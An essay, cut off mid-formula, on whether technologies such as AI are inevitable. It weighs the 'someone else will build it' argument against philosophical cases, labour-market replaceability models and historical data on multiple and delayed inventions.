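# Is technological progress inevitable? Historical restraint and the case for a responsible leader

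## What does it mean to say that a technology is inevitable?

The inevitability argument is the claim that a technology will arrive whatever any particular person, company or country decides, so refusing to build it is pointless. People made similar claims about atomic weapons and the World Wide Web, and the argument is now common in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). Its proponents often add that since somebody will build the dangerous technology, it should be somebody careful. The opposing possibility is restraint, meaning a decision to delay, limit, abandon or never begin a technology that the actor could pursue and has some reason to want.

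Both steps appear in an email that Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, sent to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was "going to happen anyway", it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", which would recruit many of the fifty or so best researchers, pay them like start-up staff, hand the technology to the world through a nonprofit and support all regulation. Musk replied, "Probably worth a conversation". *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, from the newsletter Internal Tech Emails, reproduces the exchange, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, the company the two men helped to found later in 2015. A judge dismissed the claims in May 2026 after a jury found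 that Musk had filed too late, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026).

Altman was no fatalist. He took the arrival of AI as fixed and the identity of its builder as open, and he thought the identity mattered a good deal. The weight of the argument rests on "anyway", and people who use that word can mean at least four things:

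- People eventually build every technology that is possible (the completion claim).
- This particular technology is coming soon (the timing claim).
- Competition will force somebody to build it (the competition claim).
- My own refusal would change nothing (the futility claim).

The completion claim can be true while the other three are false. The flying shuttle, a device that speeds up weaving, appeared in 1733, after people had woven cloth without it for some five thousand years. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas attributes the delay to nobody noticing an easy improvement. The shuttle was possible and somebody eventually built it, as the completion claim predicts. Yet for most of those five thousand years, a forecast that it was coming soon would have been wrong. Weavers presumably competed for customers throughout that time, but competition did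 not produce the shuttle. And an inventor who had thought of it in antiquity and kept quiet might have delayed it for centuries.

The timing claim also does not establish the futility claim. A technology may be close because one group is about to finish it, in which case that group's refusal to continue would matter a great deal. Researchers who forecast AI within ten years partly because people like them are working on it cannot cite that forecast as proof that their own work makes no difference. They need evidence of replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if they did not.

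The competition claim comes closest to showing that restraint is futile, but only for a party acting alone. In a race, each party speeds up or takes fewer precautions because it fears that another will finish first. A party that drops out alone may achieve nothing, but an agreement among all the parties could stop the race. Altman's email mixes up these two cases. He asks whether anyone can stop humanity from developing AI, which is a question about everyone, and then draws a conclusion about what one small group should do.

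### The completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most careful version of the completion claim in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His technological completion conjecture holds that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development efforts "effectively cease". "Possible" here means consistent with physical laws and material constraints. The conjecture is about capabilities, such as being able to fly, rather than particular machines, which is much of why it is plausible. If nobody funds the direct route to a capability, people may still reach it by an indirect one, or general advances in instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that it takes only a tiny effort.

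Bostrom points out that the conjecture is not true by definition and describes two ways it could fail. Some capability might be physically possible but too hard to develop with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop a capability but never do so, even though other research continues. Permanent restraint would be a failure of the second kind, so the conjecture implies that no such refusal lasts forever. Bostrom does not claim to have proved this. He allows that a reader might find the underlying idea plausible and still look for exceptions, or might accept the conjecture but doubt its condition, because scientific work could stop before it is complete.

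The claim tends to become broader when people repeat it. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, a reference entry on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, extends it to every technological capability that the laws of physics allow. This version omits the words "important basic", so a single trivial gadget that nobody ever makes would refute it.

Even in its strongest form, the conjecture leaves nearly all practical questions open. It doesn't specify when a technology will arrive. Bostrom notes that research funding can bring some capabilities forward, and he regards his view as consistent with the possibility that in a re-run of history the Industrial Revolution might have come at a very different time and place, or not at all. He compares long-range prediction to guessing where a traveller will be, which may be hard one hour into her trip but easy after five,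 when she will have arrived. The conjecture also doesn't specify who will build a technology or whether there will be safeguards. Bostrom says a capability's consequences may depend on the order in which technologies appear, the social and legal frameworks around them, the choices of individuals and institutions, and luck. People might obtain a capability and never use it. For similar reasons he avoids the word "progress", which suggests that things are getting better, and prefers "technological development".

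So a person can fully accept the conjecture and still think it well worth delaying a dangerous technology by fifty years, or making sure that defenses against it are developed first. Bostrom recommends something similar in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. His principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies, above all those that threaten human survival, and speed up those that protect against such threats.

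### Determinism and its critics

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to the results. Bostrom does not endorse the strong versions of it. Most scholars who study technology go further and hold that societies shape the technologies they get, through money, law, taste and conflict. *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) contrasts this academic consensus with public talk about AI, using the American senator Bernie Sanders as its example. In a video lecture of October 2025, Sanders described AI and robotics as forces that were going to transform the country, and left open only who would gain and who would suffer. The remedies he proposed, including a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay, are ways of adapting to AI once it is here. The essay criticizes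 such talk for letting people put guardrails around AI but giving them no say in its design.

The political theorist Langdon Winner explained how a technology that people chose can come to look as if nobody chose it. He argued in 1980 that people have the most latitude when a technique is new, and that their early decisions then become fixed in equipment, investment and habit. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) retells one of his cases, a mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed in the 1950s. The machine's high initial cost suited large farms, and an estimated 32,000 jobs disappeared. When an organisation representing farmworkers sued university officials for spending public money on a machine that served a few private interests, many people saw the objectors as opponents of technology itself. That reaction assumes farm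 machinery could develop in only one way, but the plaintiffs were objecting to a path the university had chosen.

These critics are persuasive about harvesters, but they don't refute the claim about competition. Rivalry between companies or states is itself a social force, so someone can agree that societies shape their technologies and add that ours is a society of competitors, none of whom dares to stop. The critics do refute the idea that there were never any choices to make.

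If there are choices, one of them is to refuse. The computer scientist Bill Joy made the best-known case for refusal in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a 2000 essay about the dangers of coming technologies, including AI. Joy argued that no shield against them would be viable, and concluded that "the only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment", meaning limits on developing technologies that are too dangerous. He drew on the example of arms control for nuclear and biological weapons. Maas, who quotes Joy in the Verfassungsblog essay, finds his account of the specific risks partly out of date, but thinks it is still worth asking whether anyone could bring about relinquishment if safety required it.

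### Kinds of restraint

Relinquishment is the most drastic form of restraint. Milder forms include delay, as when a government holds up a programme for a decade. But not every delay counts as restraint. Weavers who never thought of the flying shuttle were not refusing it. Investors in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament had outlawed them, but they were at least holding back from something they knew about.

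An actor can also limit use, which leaves the capability in existence but rules out some or all of its applications. Maas credits treaties with ending the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. Abandonment means stopping work already under way. In Maas's survey, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. Sometimes an actor never starts. The physicist Edward Teller had plans for a bomb with a yield of ten gigatons, but they were never carried out.

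The completion conjecture affects some of these much more than others. If it is true, abandoning an important capability, or never starting on it, cannot keep it out of the world forever, but the conjecture is no objection to delaying a technology or restricting its use. Maas reserves the word "restraint" for withholding a technology indefinitely, which is the kind most exposed to the conjecture, and he still thinks people underrate how often it has happened. People remember weapons that exist better than those nobody built. When a state drops a promising project because of risk or moral concern, later observers tend to decide that it would never have worked.

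### Who makes the argument about AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Computing power, or "compute", is the processing capacity, mostly in specialised chips, that developers need to train and run such models. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Nick Bostrom, quoted in his Wikipedia article, defines superintelligence as an intellect far better than human minds at almost every kind of thinking that matters.

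Leach found this argument in US Senate hearings on AI. The study sorted passages from the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024 into themes, covering about fifteen hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Industry representatives repeatedly said that AI promises enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must build it to protect American values, and senators adopted these ideas. William Dally of the chip company Nvidia told the senators that "The AI genie is already out of the bottle", since anyone could obtain the algorithms and send the software anywhere. Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a proposed pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the situation to a gold rush without rules.

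These are different claims. Dally's point was that nobody can recall what is already published, which is reasonable but has little bearing on models that do not exist yet. Blumenthal was describing a race with nobody to police it. He was one of the few people in the country in a position to write the missing rules, so any prediction that they would stay missing was partly a prediction about his own actions. Altman also testified. As Leach reads him, he never explicitly called AI inevitable, but offered a choice between releasing it gradually and building it in secret before releasing it all at once. He did not include the option of not building it.

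Leach writes as a critic of the industry and did the thematic reading alone, without counting how often each idea came up, so the reading cannot show how dominant the belief in inevitability was. Leach also says in one passage that ten of sixteen participants came from the industry, which is inconsistent with the 21 witnesses given in another. The senators did hear from dissenters, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers who had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause.

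One of Leach's observations is persuasive regardless. The same witnesses who called AI unstoppable also warned that heavy regulation would stifle it. These statements conflict if both are about the technology itself. They fit together better if regulation threatens the American share of it, and Dally did speak of "preserving the U.S. lead". But then the claim has changed from "nobody can stop this" to "if we stop, others will not", which needs evidence about those others.

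The belief is much older than the companies. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it to the historian Henry Adams, who in the 1900s extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction to a general law of acceleration and expected the pace of technology to become practically infinite by 2025. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge published what the paper calls the first printed claim that a technological "singularity", a point past which machine intelligence would transform human life beyond recognition, was bound to come. Ten years later he argued that it would come because the stakes would be so high that people would do anything to get there first. The inventor Ray Kurzweil then generalized the exponential improvement of microchips into a law of history, and the paper finds the same pattern of thought in Altman and in Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft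 AI.

The paper is mainly about whether AGI will transform society, not whether anyone could prevent it, so it bears chiefly on the timing claim. It is critical of the believers, who must assume that exponential growth will continue, and fairly critical of the doubters too. Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's most persistent critic, once fitted a levelling-off curve to internet adoption and expected use to level off at around 72 per cent, but in the United States it has since passed 90 per cent. Extrapolating from past trends seems unreliable whether the forecast is for continued growth or a plateau.

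Where Fisher and Severini do address prevention, they argue that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. In their view, companies and states that think AGI is certain feel immense pressure to reach it first. Fisher and Severini do not measure this effect. Altman's email is at least a clear example of it, since his conviction that nobody could stop AI led him to propose another project to build it. But the email does not show whether AI would have come any later if he had kept the thought to himself.

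## Does it make no difference who builds it?

People who say "if I don't build it, someone else will" usually leave the rest of the argument unstated. Written out in full, it has five premises:

- Somebody else is able and willing to build the technology.
- They would do so soon enough that my refusal gains no useful time.
- Their version would be no better than mine.
- My refusal would not influence what anyone else does.
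- Only the consequences of an act determine whether it is right.

If all five are true, I do no wrong by building it, because nothing is worse than it would have been anyway. If the other version would be worse than mine, the argument implies that I ought to build it.

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams invented a case that seems to satisfy every factual premise. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and his wife's job strains the family. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on even if George refuses, and that the post will go to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and would pursue the research more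 zealously. The older man is making the offer partly because this rival alarms him.

Williams could simply stipulate what the rival would do. Outside a thought experiment, somebody has to find out.

### Why replacement is usually partial

The older chemist assumes that the number of weapons researchers is fixed, so that George can affect only who does the work. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours used to promote similar reasoning about good jobs. A surgeon who performs a hundred life-saving operations saves fewer than a hundred lives, because somebody else would probably have taken the post. But the organisation's *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gave the idea less weight, partly because a skilled job that one person turns down often goes unfilled. It also warned against using the idea to ignore the direct harm a job does.

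A simple model of supply and demand shows why replacement tends to be partial. Suppose one worker withdraws from an industry. Employers are now one worker short at the old rate of pay, so pay rises slightly. The rise attracts some new workers and leads employers to do without some others. Let S be the number of workers who come forward for each unit increase in pay, and D the number of jobs that employers cut. Pay rises until the newcomers and the lost jobs together close the gap of one worker, which happens when it has gone up by 1/(D+S). Employment therefore falls by

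D/(D+S)

and newcomers make up the remaining S/(D+S). If an extra $1,000 a year would attract 10 workers and eliminate 30 jobs, one withdrawal raises pay by $25 and eliminates three quarters of a job on average. If D and S are equal, it eliminates half a job. Replacement is complete only if employers will not cut any jobs as pay rises, or if newcomers will arrive in unlimited numbers at the slightest increase.

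80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* applies the same model to the reverse case, a worker who joins an industry. It estimates that joining a profession with a fixed number of training places, such as medicine, adds almost no jobs. Banking and consultancy probably gain less than half a job, because workers move easily in and out of them. Charities may gain between a half and one, because people who want to work for a charity don't readily leave when pay falls. A very specialised employer that cannot find enough suitable people may gain close to one. These are informed guesses about how each market works, because economists have measured few of the responses for individual industries.

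Some firms hire everyone who meets their standard. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, gives the trading firm Jane Street as an example, and argues that if a qualified person stays away from such a firm, it has one employee fewer. A commenter, Paul, objected that the standard can change. As people leave a sector, its firms find it worth hiring candidates they would once have rejected, which brings the result back towards the ordinary model. This seems right in the long run, but the replacement is then someone the firm previously thought not good enough, so less work may get done even if the post is filled.

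*How Substitutable Are Workers?*, by Jäger and Heining, provides some direct evidence on how easily firms replace people, using German administrative data on 34,000 unexpected worker deaths. After a death, the remaining workers' wages rose on average, and they became more likely to stay. If the firm could immediately hire an equivalent worker from outside, the death should make little difference to their pay. Colleagues in the same occupation gained, which suggests they were filling in for the person who died. When a high-skilled or specialised worker died, wages fell for colleagues in other occupations, presumably because their work was worth less without that person. Replacement costs were larger for specialised skills and in markets with few suitable workers or employers.

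The study doesn't give the value of D/(D+S) for a whole industry, and a sudden death is more disruptive than a candidate turning down an offer. But it is evidence against the idea that employers can replace a specialist at no cost. The first people able to develop a new technology are likely to be specialists in a thin market.

### Delay and the quality of the substitute

Even if someone else eventually takes the job, George's refusal may delay the research, by up to a year if the laboratory needs that long to find another chemist of his ability. The delay could achieve nothing, or it could allow time for a treaty or a vaccine. It will tend to be short when several groups are already close to the same result, and the many cases of simultaneous invention suggest that they often are.

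The older chemist's main point is that George would do less damage than his rival. How much less he must do depends on how likely the rival is to take the job if George refuses. Suppose George would do harm h, the rival would do harm r, and the chance of replacement is p. The expected harm if George refuses is p times r, so taking the job is less harmful only if r is more than h/p. If replacement is certain, the rival only has to be more harmful than George. If the chance is one in two, the rival must be more than twice as harmful, and if it is one in four, more than four times. People who think they would be somewhat more careful than the next person often skip this calculation, and the difference may be too small to make taking the job the less harmful choice.

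If George takes the job and the rival is as keen on weapons research as the older chemist says, the rival may well apply to another weapons laboratory. George would then have joined the field without keeping the rival out of it. If the rival would have left a different weapons post to take this one, George's refusal would open a vacancy there. A full comparison has to account for these knock-on effects, as 80,000 Hours notes in defining what it calls correct replaceability.

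### Small shares of a large harm

80,000 Hours has a good answer to the objection that one worker among thousands can't affect pay. Employers don't revise their plans every time a candidate withdraws, but if a thousand withdrawals would change what employers do, some of them must tip an employer into changing its plans. Nobody knows in advance which ones will, so each person should count the average effect, which is a thousandth of the total.

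The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined excuses of this sort in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He distinguishes between two kinds of threshold. An election has an absolute threshold because a candidate either wins or loses, so a single vote may have no effect on the result. But if I run an electric heater during a power shortage, I may lengthen everyone's blackout by a hundredth of a second. This effect is real but too small for anyone to notice, so it falls below what Glover calls a discrimination threshold.

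Glover shows why such effects still count with a story about a hundred armed bandits who steal lunch from a hundred unarmed villagers, each bandit taking one villager's meal. The next week the bandits feel uneasy about doing this again, so each takes one bean from every villager's bowl of a hundred beans instead. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so the bandits leave satisfied that none of them has harmed anyone, but the villagers have still lost their lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager, and he calls this the principle of divisibility. He is inclined to make an exception where the small effects never add up to anything noticeable, as when only one person in the country ignores the appeal to save electricity.

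Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagined a similar case in which each of a thousand torturers presses a button that slightly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference any one torturer makes, but together the torturers cause agony. Parfit thought an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if nobody could notice the effect of that act alone.

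Glover and Parfit give a convincing answer to an engineer on a large weapons project who says that her part is too small to matter. They don't yet have an answer for George, who would be replaced if he refused. If one bandit stays at home, the villagers keep a hundred beans between them, but if a spare bandit takes his place, they keep none. "My share is tiny" and "somebody would replace me" are therefore different excuses, and a person who has lost the argument on one can easily switch to the other.

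### When a refusal influences others

Glover doesn't think it helps to answer these excuses with the common question of what would happen if everyone did the same. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he points out that the answer depends on how we describe the act. If every scientist worked on chemical weapons, the results would be terrible. But George would be accepting a job that somebody equally qualified would otherwise take, and if everyone in that position accepted, the results would be the same as if they had all refused. Leaving other people's behaviour out of the description can be dangerous. A state facing a nuclear-armed enemy might decide that everybody ought to disarm, and then be destroyed because it disarmed alone.

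Glover thinks it more promising to look at the side effects of taking the job. A scientist who refuses is free to look for useful research, which the other applicants may have no interest in doing. His refusal may slightly lower the standing of weapons work among colleagues who respect him, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he accepts and plans to work just hard enough to keep his job, he has to deceive his employer for years, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. This counts against the older chemist's plan, which relies on George being bad at the work.

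Williams gives such effects less weight, because an example influences others only if people know about it and the person has some standing, and George is too obscure. Glover accepts that side effects don't always favour refusal. An unknown scientist with a large family and no other prospects might have little influence and a lot to lose. But when the head of a laboratory, a large company or a government refuses, others are watching, and some of them will be deciding what to do themselves.

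Glover also describes spirals, in which the number of people doing something affects how many others do it. When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls and more people sell. A small political party that gains votes may look like a possible winner and so gain more. Nobody can say exactly where a spiral will begin, so a person who cares about consequences should consider whether an act might start one, even if the act seems trivial by itself.

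The belief that somebody else will build a technology can start a spiral of this kind. Suppose two laboratories would both prefer that nobody built a certain weapon, but each is afraid of being the only one without it. Each laboratory scores the outcome 3 if neither builds, 2 if it builds alone, 1 if both build and 0 if only the other builds. It then does better to hold back if the chance that the other will build is below one half. If both laboratories think the chance is higher than that, both will build, and each will see the other's work as proof that it was right. If both think the chance is lower, neither will build, and that prediction will also be correct.

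In this example, the forecast "they will build it anyway" may be accurate, but it is a mistake to treat the other side's decision as fixed, because it depends on what they expect us to do. A visible halt, or an agreement with inspections, could change both sides' decisions. A laboratory that cannot reassure its rival may still be right to expect the worst, but the reason is the lack of an agreement rather than the nature of technology.

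If building alone scores 4 and the other scores stay the same, each laboratory does better by building, regardless of what the other does, and a promise to hold back gives the rival no reason to stop. The forecast then holds for unilateral restraint, although both laboratories would still prefer an enforceable ban to both building. The forecast also holds if the rival wants the technology for reasons unrelated to us, such as profit or a conflict with a third party, or if it has nearly finished.

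So we need to know why a rival is building, not just that it is. To the extent that AI companies are acting out of fear of each other, reassurance could weaken the pressure to be first that Fisher and Severini describe, but it could not weaken the pressure that comes from expecting to make a fortune.

### George's integrity

If the older chemist is right about all the facts, George should take the job according to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Williams adds that utilitarians would consider this answer obviously correct, and he thinks they are wrong.

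Williams's objection starts from what he calls negative responsibility. If only outcomes matter, I am as responsible for what I allow others to do as for what I do myself. George's opposition to chemical weapons is then just one preference among many, and he must put it aside because another man has different aims. But for Williams, a person's deepest commitments are part of who that person is, and his actions should come from them. Demanding that George drop his commitment whenever other people's plans change the calculation is "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity". Whether George would feel miserable in the job is a separate matter. A utilitarian can add misery to the calculation, though Williams argues that a strict one should give it little or no weight, since by utilitarian standards George would have nothing to feel bad about.

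Williams thinks integrity can be outweighed. In his companion case, a traveller called Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot one. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably, but not obviously, right that Jim should do it. If Jim refuses, he still hasn't made anybody shoot, and the captain would be lying if he told him "you leave me with no alternative".

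Glover replies that when someone keeps his hands clean in such a case, other people are likely to suffer for it. He names this idea of keeping one's hands clean after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave person may have to let lies into the world but should not help them in. Glover admires people who live this way, but we can admire someone's character and still think that he acted wrongly. If Jim says he cannot bring himself to shoot, Glover sees a fine quality that influences him too strongly. It would be different if Jim refused because he had read an article by Bernard Williams and thought he must protect his integrity, even though shooting would save nineteen lives. Moral feelings are also not always reliable. An atheist who was brought up to go to church may still feel guilty about staying in bed on Sunday.

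Yet the excuse that someone else would do it anyway justifies a great deal if only consequences count. Glover observes that someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer, and that most of us would not take the excuse seriously from either. He doesn't think this refutes the excuse, and he distrusts lists of absolute prohibitions because nobody has explained how to decide what goes on them. But anyone who would turn down the torturer's job even if a replacement were certain has rejected the premise that only consequences count.

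Glover's argument is more persuasive when the stakes are as unequal as they are for Jim, and Williams comes close to conceding this. George could do less good for other people, and his evidence is weaker, because Jim can see the soldiers and their guns while George has only the word of a man who wants him to take the job. Those who say they must build a dangerous technology to prevent a disaster are claiming to be in Jim's position, so they need evidence more like Jim's.

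### The strongest version of the argument

The case for building is strongest when someone else would certainly build a worse version soon after. If a rival already has the staff, money and designs, would finish a few weeks after us, and has no interest in safety, our refusal would only delay the technology by a few weeks and give the world the more dangerous version. Refusal is then hard to justify unless some acts are wrong whatever their consequences. Some AI companies defend their work with a version of this argument, in which a careful developer has to stay at the front of the field.

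Someone who justifies building a technology by arguing that a rival would build it anyway would have to identify the rival and show that it could finish without them. This is hard to show because the rival may depend on their work, by copying published results, hiring trained staff or raising money from investors impressed by an earlier success. They would also have to estimate how much time a refusal would gain and explain why nobody could use that time. Their version would have to be safer than the rival's and remain so under competition, and the less likely the rival was to replace them, the larger the safety margin would have to be. They would also have to consider whether their entry would speed up the rival or bring in others, and whether the rival would accept an agreement to stop.

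Williams complains that people let very implausible predictions pass when these support the respectable moral answer. It is also tempting to let them pass when they support taking a well-paid job. The older chemist may be honest about what he thinks the rival would do, but George should still ask him how he knows, and whether the laboratory has made the rival an offer.

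## Do inventions arrive whoever works on them?

The premise that somebody else would soon build the same thing has considerable historical support. "Are Inventions Inevitable?", a 1922 paper by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus. Four observers discovered sunspots in 1611. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at the theory of natural selection. In 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's telephone application reached the patent office only hours before a filing from his competitor Elisha Gray.

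Ogburn argued that inventors mostly recombine what their culture already has. People had wanted faster transport and fewer infant deaths for thousands of years, but they lacked the knowledge to achieve them. Once the pieces exist, several people can put them together. Ogburn thought it highly probable that somebody would make a steamboat once boats and steam engines existed. He was less sure about the wheel, which people probably invented only once. Many inventions have a single inventor, but he didn't count this against his explanation, since nobody has a reason to reinvent something that is already widely known.

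Robert Merton, also a sociologist, went further in 1961. He had collected more than 260 cases, and he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). A multiple is a discovery that several people make independently, so on this view the discoveries that need explaining are those with only one discoverer. Merton pointed to Henry Cavendish, many of whose results remained unknown after his death until other scientists discovered them independently. Merton still allowed for genius, but he thought a genius does the work of many less talented scientists, who would eventually have made the same discoveries between them. Merton (1963) noted in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that this theory was itself a multiple, because scholars had kept rediscovering it for more than a century.

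### What the lists leave out

The economist Matt Clancy objects in *How common is independent discovery?* that such lists show that two people can have the same idea, but not how often this happens, because nobody counted the ideas that only one person had. The lists also can't include inventions that nobody ever made. In each of the 148 entries, somebody else was already working on the same invention, so the list can't show what happens when a whole field stops.

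The entries also group things that were only roughly alike. Ogburn and Thomas warned that one person's contribution was sometimes more complete than another's. They credited both Immanuel Kant and Pierre-Simon Laplace with the theory that the solar system formed from a cloud of matter, though Laplace gave more scientific detail. Their steamboat entry lists five claimants. Such entries are good enough to show that several people were reaching similar ideas, but they are weaker evidence of whether a particular dangerous device would have appeared anyway.

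Each multiple discovery also counts as one entry, however long the second inventor would have taken. Gray may have been only hours behind Bell, although he had not necessarily got as far. Kant published 41 years before Laplace. Gregor Mendel reported his experiments on heredity in 1865, and three other botanists reached similar results in 1900. Since hardly anyone had noticed Mendel's paper, the 35-year gap is roughly how long the discovery would have been delayed without him. A delay that long would matter a great deal if the discovery were dangerous.

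Merton also noted that historians know who solved a problem but seldom know how many others tried and failed, so nobody can say how many scientists it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. If funders cut the number, he wrote, a discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a while. He was arguing against officials who wanted to save money by eliminating duplicate research, but the point also limits his own theory. He claimed that discoveries become virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators turn their attention to the problem, and people can change how many investigators do so.

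### How often somebody else gets there

In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, tried to count how often several people work on the same invention. He took about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 and searched the history of each for other people working on it. He left out apparent copies, such as the vulcanised rubber that Thomas Hancock developed after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's. In 105 cases, somebody else had at least described a version that could plausibly have worked or had seriously tried to build one. In 72 cases, or 38 per cent, somebody else had succeeded or come close. For example, seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another.

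Potter had to make many judgement calls about which efforts were independent. Even so, 38 per cent is high, especially as the first success must have led some rivals to give up. But these were among the most important inventions of the period, and most still had no second success on record.

The rate is much lower in ordinary research. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied structural biology, which works out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Researchers in the field usually have to deposit a finished structure in a shared database before they can publish it, and the deposit normally stays confidential until publication. A team that loses a race to publish therefore still leaves a record. According to Clancy's account of their work, more than one team independently worked out the structure of about 2.9 per cent of the proteins deposited between 1999 and 2017.

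An older survey suggests a similar figure. In 1966 Hagstrom asked 1,947 academics whether anyone had ever beaten them to a result, and 63 per cent said yes, but only 1.2 per cent said it had already happened on their current project. Clancy reasons that if those projects were half finished on average, about 2.5 per cent of projects are beaten to a result. For American patents he estimates a rate of just 0.02 per cent, by comparing 1,329 official disputes over who invented something first with some 6.3 million successful applications. That rate covers only inventors who applied at nearly the same time, and others may have dropped an idea when they found an existing patent on it.

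When there is a race, the runner-up usually finishes too. Hill and Stein (2025) report in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that losing teams received 21 per cent fewer citations, but in the paper's 2023 draft those teams were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish. Removing the winner of such a race would have delayed biology only by the interval between the two teams. The sample favours this conclusion, because a team enters the data only after it has deposited a structure, when most of the work is done.

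The gap between 38 per cent and 3 per cent probably comes from differences in how important the problems were. Hill and Stein used what was known about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations a paper on it would attract, and far more teams worked on the promising proteins. The most popular group of related proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) reports that competition led teams to finish the more promising structures faster but to a lower standard, and that the pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first.

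Clancy concludes that if one scientist missed a central idea, plenty of others would be likely to find it, but that this is much less true of peripheral ideas. He worries most about ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people are looking for them. Potter doubts that many of these are missed, because his list includes some, such as electrical induction, and the overall rate of multiple invention was still high. He admits this is weak evidence, because he didn't separate out the inventions whose importance people had recognised in advance.

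### Inventions that came late

Penicillin came late despite an obvious need for it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing, but nobody made a serious effort to develop it as a drug until 1939 (Katja Grace, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, 2022). People had noticed this effect in moulds and plants over the preceding millennia, but had made so little of it that Fleming's observation counted as new. Around 1930, some 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses. Penicillin would not have saved all of them, and it was hard to purify, so neglect wasn't the only reason for the delay. But a serious effort took eleven years to begin, and a strong believer in inevitability would expect a need on that scale to attract one within a year or two.

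The flying shuttle of 1733 is a clearer case because it needed no new science. The weaver pulls a cord to shoot the shuttle across the loom instead of passing it through by hand. The device is mostly wood and string, which ancient weavers had, and weaving had been a common occupation for millennia. But the arrival of an invention depends on how many people are trying to improve the equipment, and among weavers that number may usually have been close to zero.

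Both cases refute the crude idea that an invention appears as soon as it is possible and useful. They are consistent with Merton, who said that enough investigators also have to be paying attention.

Potter later tried to find out how common such waits are. In an essay excerpted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, he asked Claude, an AI model, to estimate when people could first have made each of 166 major inventions. For 64 per cent, the earliest plausible date was no more than fifty years before the actual one. But 30 inventions took over a century longer than they had to, including eight that took over a thousand years longer. All but one of those 30 appeared before 1900. Medical inventions had the longest waits and electronic ones the shortest.

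Potter stresses that these dates are an AI model's guesses, and some of the long waits are less strange than they look. People could have built the dandy horse, a wooden forerunner of the bicycle, in antiquity, but it was not much use as transport. The hypodermic needle probably had to wait for a drug worth injecting. Other inventions, such as the safety pin, seem to have been useful ideas that nobody happened to have. The trend towards shorter waits is good evidence for inevitability, though the method makes recent waits look somewhat shorter than they are, because the list omits anything that became possible in, say, 1950 but that nobody has thought of yet.

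### How much time a withdrawal gains

Clancy turns his figures into a rough estimate of how long the world would wait if a scientist dropped an idea. If the chance that somebody else publishes it in any given year is p, the chance that nobody has done so after n years is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 2 or 3 per cent, the chance that the idea is still missing after twenty years is between 54 and 67 per cent. If p is 10 per cent, as it might be for an important idea, the chance is only 12 per cent. Clancy assumes that p stays constant, but it could rise as scientists fill in the surrounding knowledge, or fall as they move on to other things.

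The same approach shows how much depends on the number of groups at work. Suppose that k equally good groups are working separately on a problem, and that any one of them alone would take 1/q years on average. If each is as likely to succeed at one time as at another, the average wait for the first success is 1/(kq) years. If one group leaves, the wait grows by

1/(k(k − 1)q)

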